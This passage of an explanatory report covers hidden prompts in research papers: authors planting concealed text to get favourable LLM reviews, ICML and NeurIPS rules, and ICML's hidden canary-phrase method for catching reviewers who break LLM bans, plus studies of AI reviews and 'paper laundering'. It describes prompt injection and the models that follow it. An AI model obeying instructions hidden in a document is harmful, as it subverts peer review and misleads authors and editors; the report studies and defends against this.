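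ICML sets a lower threshold, calling a hidden prompt "scientific misconduct" if the author intended it to obtain a favourable review from an LLM, whether or not it worked. Gitanjali Yadav, a biologist at the Indian National Institute of Plant Genome Research, also told Nature that such messages should count as misconduct. The conference that rejected the anonymous author's paper also called the prompt misconduct, although its policies did not explicitly ban hidden prompts. The author told Mamano that they had not realised until then that the prompt was a problem.

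Some of this disagreement is only about how to define misconduct. A hidden prompt does not fabricate data or steal anyone's work, so it falls outside the narrow American definition, and Xie was right that it is not traditional misconduct. ICML used the word more broadly, to cover an attempt to subvert its review process.

The rest of the disagreement concerns intent and effect. An author can want a favourable review without understanding that this way of getting one is dishonest. ICML's test depends only on whether the author wanted a favourable review, which the wording of the prompt usually makes clear. Lin's more serious category also requires proof of deception and of an effect on the decision. An effect would be very hard to prove, so under Lin's approach almost every known case would remain a questionable research practice.

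Neither label shows which of a paper's authors should be held responsible for the prompt. Rudzicz and Xie said they had not known about the prompts in their papers. Mamano's anonymous author had added one without consulting the co-authors, who accepted it after the rejection. ICML requires the submitting author to make sure every co-author has seen and approved the final version, but a co-author can read the whole PDF carefully and still miss a line of white text. To discipline the person responsible, a university has to find out who added the line and who knew about it. NUS has not said publicly which of *Meta-Reasoner*'s six authors added the prompt.

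## What rules did conferences make, and why do they now hide prompts themselves?

In July 2025, ICML ruled that authors who hide prompts to get favourable reviews commit misconduct. For its 2026 conference, ICML itself hid prompts in papers to catch reviewers who used LLMs after agreeing not to. It rejected 497 papers as a result. NeurIPS also planted prompts a few months later.

### The ruling of July 2025

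ICML published its statement on 11 July 2025, ten days after Nikkei's report. In it, ICML accepted hidden prompts that only reveal whether a reviewer is using an LLM.

The organisers learned of the problem after they had decided which papers to accept. A preliminary search found a handful of hidden prompts among the accepted papers. The organisers thought rejection would be too severe, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel. They contacted the authors and reported them to ICML's Oversight Committee and Board. The statement gives no figure for rejected papers, so the total among submissions is unknown.

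### Stricter rules for 2026

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids "any attempts at prompt injection" and allows the organisers to reject every submission by anyone who co-wrote an offending paper, even if that person did not know about the prompt. ICML may also tell other conferences and journals, if they ask, who broke its rules.

In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warn heads of research groups in particular. If a professor is an author on ten submissions and a student hides a prompt in one of them, ICML could reject all ten. This rule means ICML doesn't have to find out who added the prompt, and it gives senior authors a reason to check. But other researchers could also have their papers rejected merely because they share a co-author with the offender.

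The 2026 rule covers any text meant to manipulate an LLM and mentions favourable reviews only as an example, so an author who hid a request for a risotto recipe would probably break it too. The 2025 statement accepted detection prompts without specifying who could plant them, but under the new rule only the organisers can safely do so.

NeurIPS (2026) also prohibits authors from using prompt injection or otherwise trying to manipulate reviewing. It describes adjusting visible text to please an LLM as a "gray zone", and alerts reviewers to the practice but sets no penalty for it.

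### Do organisers check?

At least one conference seems to have screened submissions for hidden prompts by the summer of 2025. The anonymous author interviewed for the Blog of the APA concluded from their paper's rejection that the conference "must have some system in place to scan for these". That is a reasonable guess, but someone could also have noticed the prompt and reported it.

Journals have the same problem. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* described a paper that the publisher had retracted from *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, had found a hidden request for a "balanced but ultimately good review" in a figure in the preprint. The preprint was on SSRN, one of the servers where Lin had found no hidden prompts in July 2025. Brown found the request by searching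 Google Scholar for wording typical of hidden prompts, then searching the PDF for "Ignore". He said the request was not in the journal's version. If it was in the copy that went to reviewers, the journal could have caught it with an equally simple search.

### Two policies for reviewers

In 2025, ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs. Before setting the rules for 2026, the organisers surveyed past reviewers. About 40% strongly preferred a complete ban, while about 30% strongly preferred a policy that allowed some use (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). These figures are rough because only 74 of the 500 reviewers invited replied.

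The organisers adopted two policies. Policy A prohibited LLMs at every stage of reviewing. Policy B let reviewers use LLMs to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own writing, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses, suggest points or write the review.

Authors could insist on Policy A for their paper, provided that all of them who were also reviewers were willing to follow it. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), authors did so for 29% of main-track papers. Reviewers also stated a preference, and ICML did not assign Policy A to anyone who had asked for Policy B. (Another 486 reviewers, recruited late, had to follow Policy A.) The organisers could therefore say that the reviewers later caught had broken a rule they had agreed to.

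### How ICML caught reviewers

The method came from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. One of them, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, was ICML's scientific integrity chair in 2026. It worked as follows:

1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random and added hidden text to the PDF that told an LLM to include both in its review.
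3. If a reviewer gave the PDF to an LLM and copied its answer, the two phrases could end up in the review.
4. The organisers searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) that the organisers detected LLM use in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under Policy A and deleted those reviews. The organisers also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged.

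Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, meaning authors who had to review other submissions to have their own considered. ICML desk-rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, without judging their merit. Some of those papers already had a full set of reviews. The rejections also penalized co-authors, who may have had nothing to do with the review.

### Could a match be a coincidence?

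The 170,000 phrases form about 14.4 billion possible pairs (170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2), so the chance that the organisers drew any particular pair for a paper was smaller than one in ten billion, as they said.

The chance of wrongly flagging a review is higher, because a review can contain several phrases from the dictionary. If a human reviewer happens to use eight of them, they make 28 pairs, and the chance that one of those pairs is the one drawn for that paper is 28 in 14.4 billion, or about one in 500 million. If all of the roughly 53,000 ICML reviews under Policy A contained eight phrases, the chance of any false match would be about one in 10,000.

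ICML's own estimate of the chance of wrongly flagging at least one review under Policy A is also one in 10,000. The eight-phrase illustration shows that this estimate is plausible, but it isn't ICML's calculation.

Ordinary AI-text detectors can't offer this kind of guarantee. They judge the style of a text, so they may repeatedly flag a person who naturally writes like an LLM. If all 53,000 reviews were human-written, a detector that was wrong about 1% of them would flag 530 as AI-written. In Rao and colleagues' method, the organisers choose the phrases at random, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how people write.

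Agarwal and colleagues take a match to show only that the reviewer used an LLM at some point, not that the LLM wrote the whole review. They make no judgement about the reviewer's intentions or the quality of the review. Any LLM use violated Policy A.

### What the hidden prompts missed

The organisers say their method was easy to get around, especially because it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. They think it may have caught only some of the most careless reviewers, those who gave the PDF to an LLM and pasted in the answer. An LLM could also ignore the hidden text, though most leading models followed it more than 80% of the time in the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline. Rao and colleagues had earlier averaged 98.6% with a made-up citation, but they tested older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

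Kim and colleagues found signs of LLM use far beyond the 506 flagged reviewers, who made up only 4% to 5% of everyone under Policy A. In an anonymous survey in July 2026, after reviewing had ended, 165 of 732 reviewers who said they had been under that policy (22.5%) admitted using an LLM. The survey excluded those ICML had caught. The respondents were not a random sample, and some may not have wanted to admit a violation even anonymously.

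Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It classified only 52% of the reviews of Policy A papers as human-written, compared with 37% for Policy B papers. Pangram makes mistakes, and when it labels a review as mixed, the reviewer may have written it and had an LLM polish it. Even so, the two results together suggest that ICML missed most violations, though the higher share of human-written reviews under Policy A suggests that the ban had some effect.

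Baumann and colleagues call ICML's policy impossible to enforce. They are right if enforcement means catching most violations, but the desk rejections show that careless reviewers now run a real risk of being caught. That risk may shrink as LLMs improve, because a model that learns to ignore instructions inside documents will ignore detection prompts as well as authors' hidden prompts. Some survey respondents praised ICML's method but thought it "already obsolete".

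### NeurIPS and the objections

NeurIPS planted detection prompts in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. The Transmitter reports that two of the phrases the prompts told an AI to include in its review were "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper". A human reviewer could easily write either, so finding one in a review would be weak evidence of AI use on its own, unless NeurIPS, like ICML, drew its phrases at random for each paper. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, said she found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the reviewers' copy of her own paper. The organisers would not discuss the details, saying that doing so would make the method less effective.

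The secrecy caused confusion. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts papers to Word documents when he reviews them, which made some of the prompts visible. He initially flagged and rejected the first of his eight papers because he thought its authors had planted the text. He withdrew the flag after finding hidden prompts in a second paper and reading about them on Reddit. Auer fears that other reviewers made the same mistake and did not correct it. NeurIPS says it has told reviewers who reported the prompts not to penalise the papers, but that does not protect a paper if a reviewer gives it a low score without reporting the prompt.

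Auer also objects to the principle, writing on LinkedIn that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship peer review depends on. Atito calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that does not solve peer review's larger problems, and thinks reviewers get too much of the blame because they are "the visible point of failure".

Shah, who shared ICML's method with NeurIPS, defends it as "viable and feasible". He says researchers showed "overwhelming support" because they were tired of colleagues who pasted in AI-generated reviews. Shah helped invent the method, so he is not a neutral judge of its reception, but some survey responses also praise it.

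The most practical of these objections is the risk of mistakes like Auer's, which NeurIPS could have reduced by telling all reviewers in advance that hidden text might come from the organisers. That would have alerted some rule-breakers, but ICML still caught 506 reviewers when its method was public. As of early December 2026, NeurIPS does not appear to have published any results from its detection prompts.

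### What may reviewers use an LLM for?

The need for detection prompts depends on what a conference or journal prohibits, and the rules vary widely.

| Conference or publisher | LLM use allowed to reviewers |
|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | None under Policy A; understanding papers and polishing text under Policy B |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Only the conference's own LLM, and only for designated papers |
| ICLR 2026 | No particular use ruled out, but reviewers must disclose it |
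| CVPR 2026 (computer vision) | None |
| Nature journals, August 2026 | Help with language; no public or unsecured AI tools for the paper's content |
| Elsevier, July 2025 | None |

The Transmitter describes the NeurIPS policy as slightly looser because reviewers could still use chatbots for background research. Lin lists Springer Nature, which owns Nature, and Wiley among the publishers that allow limited AI use if reviewers disclose it. According to Lin, Elsevier banned AI use because of confidentiality and the need for human expertise.

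ICLR focuses on the quality of reviews. Reviewers are responsible for anything an LLM writes for them, and ICLR can reject a reviewer's own papers if their reviews contain false claims or made-up references. It uses AI-text detectors only to flag suspicious reviews, which senior committee members then examine. ICLR therefore does not have to prove how a reviewer wrote a review, but it will not catch a plausible AI-written review with no obvious errors.

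Limited LLM use may make little difference to which papers are accepted. Kim and colleagues took ICML papers whose authors had allowed Policy B and randomly moved a tenth of them to Policy A. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers that were moved and 26.5% of the rest. Average scores were almost identical, and reviews under Policy B were about 7% longer. Because many reviewers broke the rules, the experiment measures the effect of the policies, not of LLM use. It also can't show what would happen if reviewers left the whole review to an LLM.

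### Official AI reviews

For its 2026 conference, AAAI, a large general AI conference, kept its human reviewers but added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. The AI reviews had no scores or recommendations. The system checked each paper in several stages, using tools to run code and search the web, then criticised and revised its own draft. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, put the cost at less than a dollar per paper.

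The survey received 5,834 responses from authors and committee members, who rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The AI reviews' biggest advantage was 0.67 points on a five-point scale, for finding technical errors. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among committee members, 49% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

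The survey shows that many people liked the reviews, but it doesn't show whether the reviews improved AAAI's decisions. Participation was voluntary, respondents knew which reviews came from the AI, and the people who built the system ran the survey. Authors were more enthusiastic than committee members, perhaps partly because the AI reviews had no scores and so could not directly lower a paper's average.

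Lin cites AAAI as an example of the controlled use of LLMs he favours. He considers a complete ban impractical, since reviewers are overworked and nobody can reliably detect every use of AI. He would let conferences and journals use LLMs openly while humans make the final decisions. He also wants clear penalties for authors and reviewers who cheat, harmless detection prompts, and automatic screening of submissions for hidden text.

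Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not write reviews. They set two minimum conditions: AI reviewers must preserve the variety of opinion that a paper gets from several experts, and authors must not be able to raise their scores without improving the science. They conclude from their experiments with paper laundering that AI reviewers fail the second condition.

For the first, they compared the wording and content of reviews. AI reviews of the same paper were more alike than human reviews were, and AI reviewers often asked the same questions about unrelated papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. If several reviewers of a paper use similar LLMs, the organisers may mistake repetition for independent agreement.

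Baumann and colleagues also looked at about 8,000 ICLR 2026 papers that had received both human and AI-generated reviews. Human scores ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with about 71% for AI scores. This is weaker evidence against AI reviewers than it looks, because the scores helped determine the decisions and decision-makers may have given less weight to reviews that seemed AI-generated.

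These findings count more against replacing human reviewers than against AAAI's approach, which adds an AI review with no score to the human reviews. But a hidden prompt or a laundered paper could still distort the AI review's comments, and the AAAI survey did not test for that.

Researchers are divided over AI reviews. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews. In the ICML 2026 survey, 54% supported at least a trial of AI reviews alongside human ones, while 30% were opposed. The questions differed, and it is easier to agree to a trial than to a permanent change.

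NeurIPS is testing another option, an LLM built into its reviewing website. Reviewers who volunteer are randomly assigned, for each paper, to work without an LLM, to use one freely, or to use one with structured guidance. Senior committee members then assess the reviews without knowing which method the reviewer used. NeurIPS records every exchange with its LLM, so it can see how reviewers used it without planting a hidden prompt, but it cannot see whether they also used a chatbot elsewhere.
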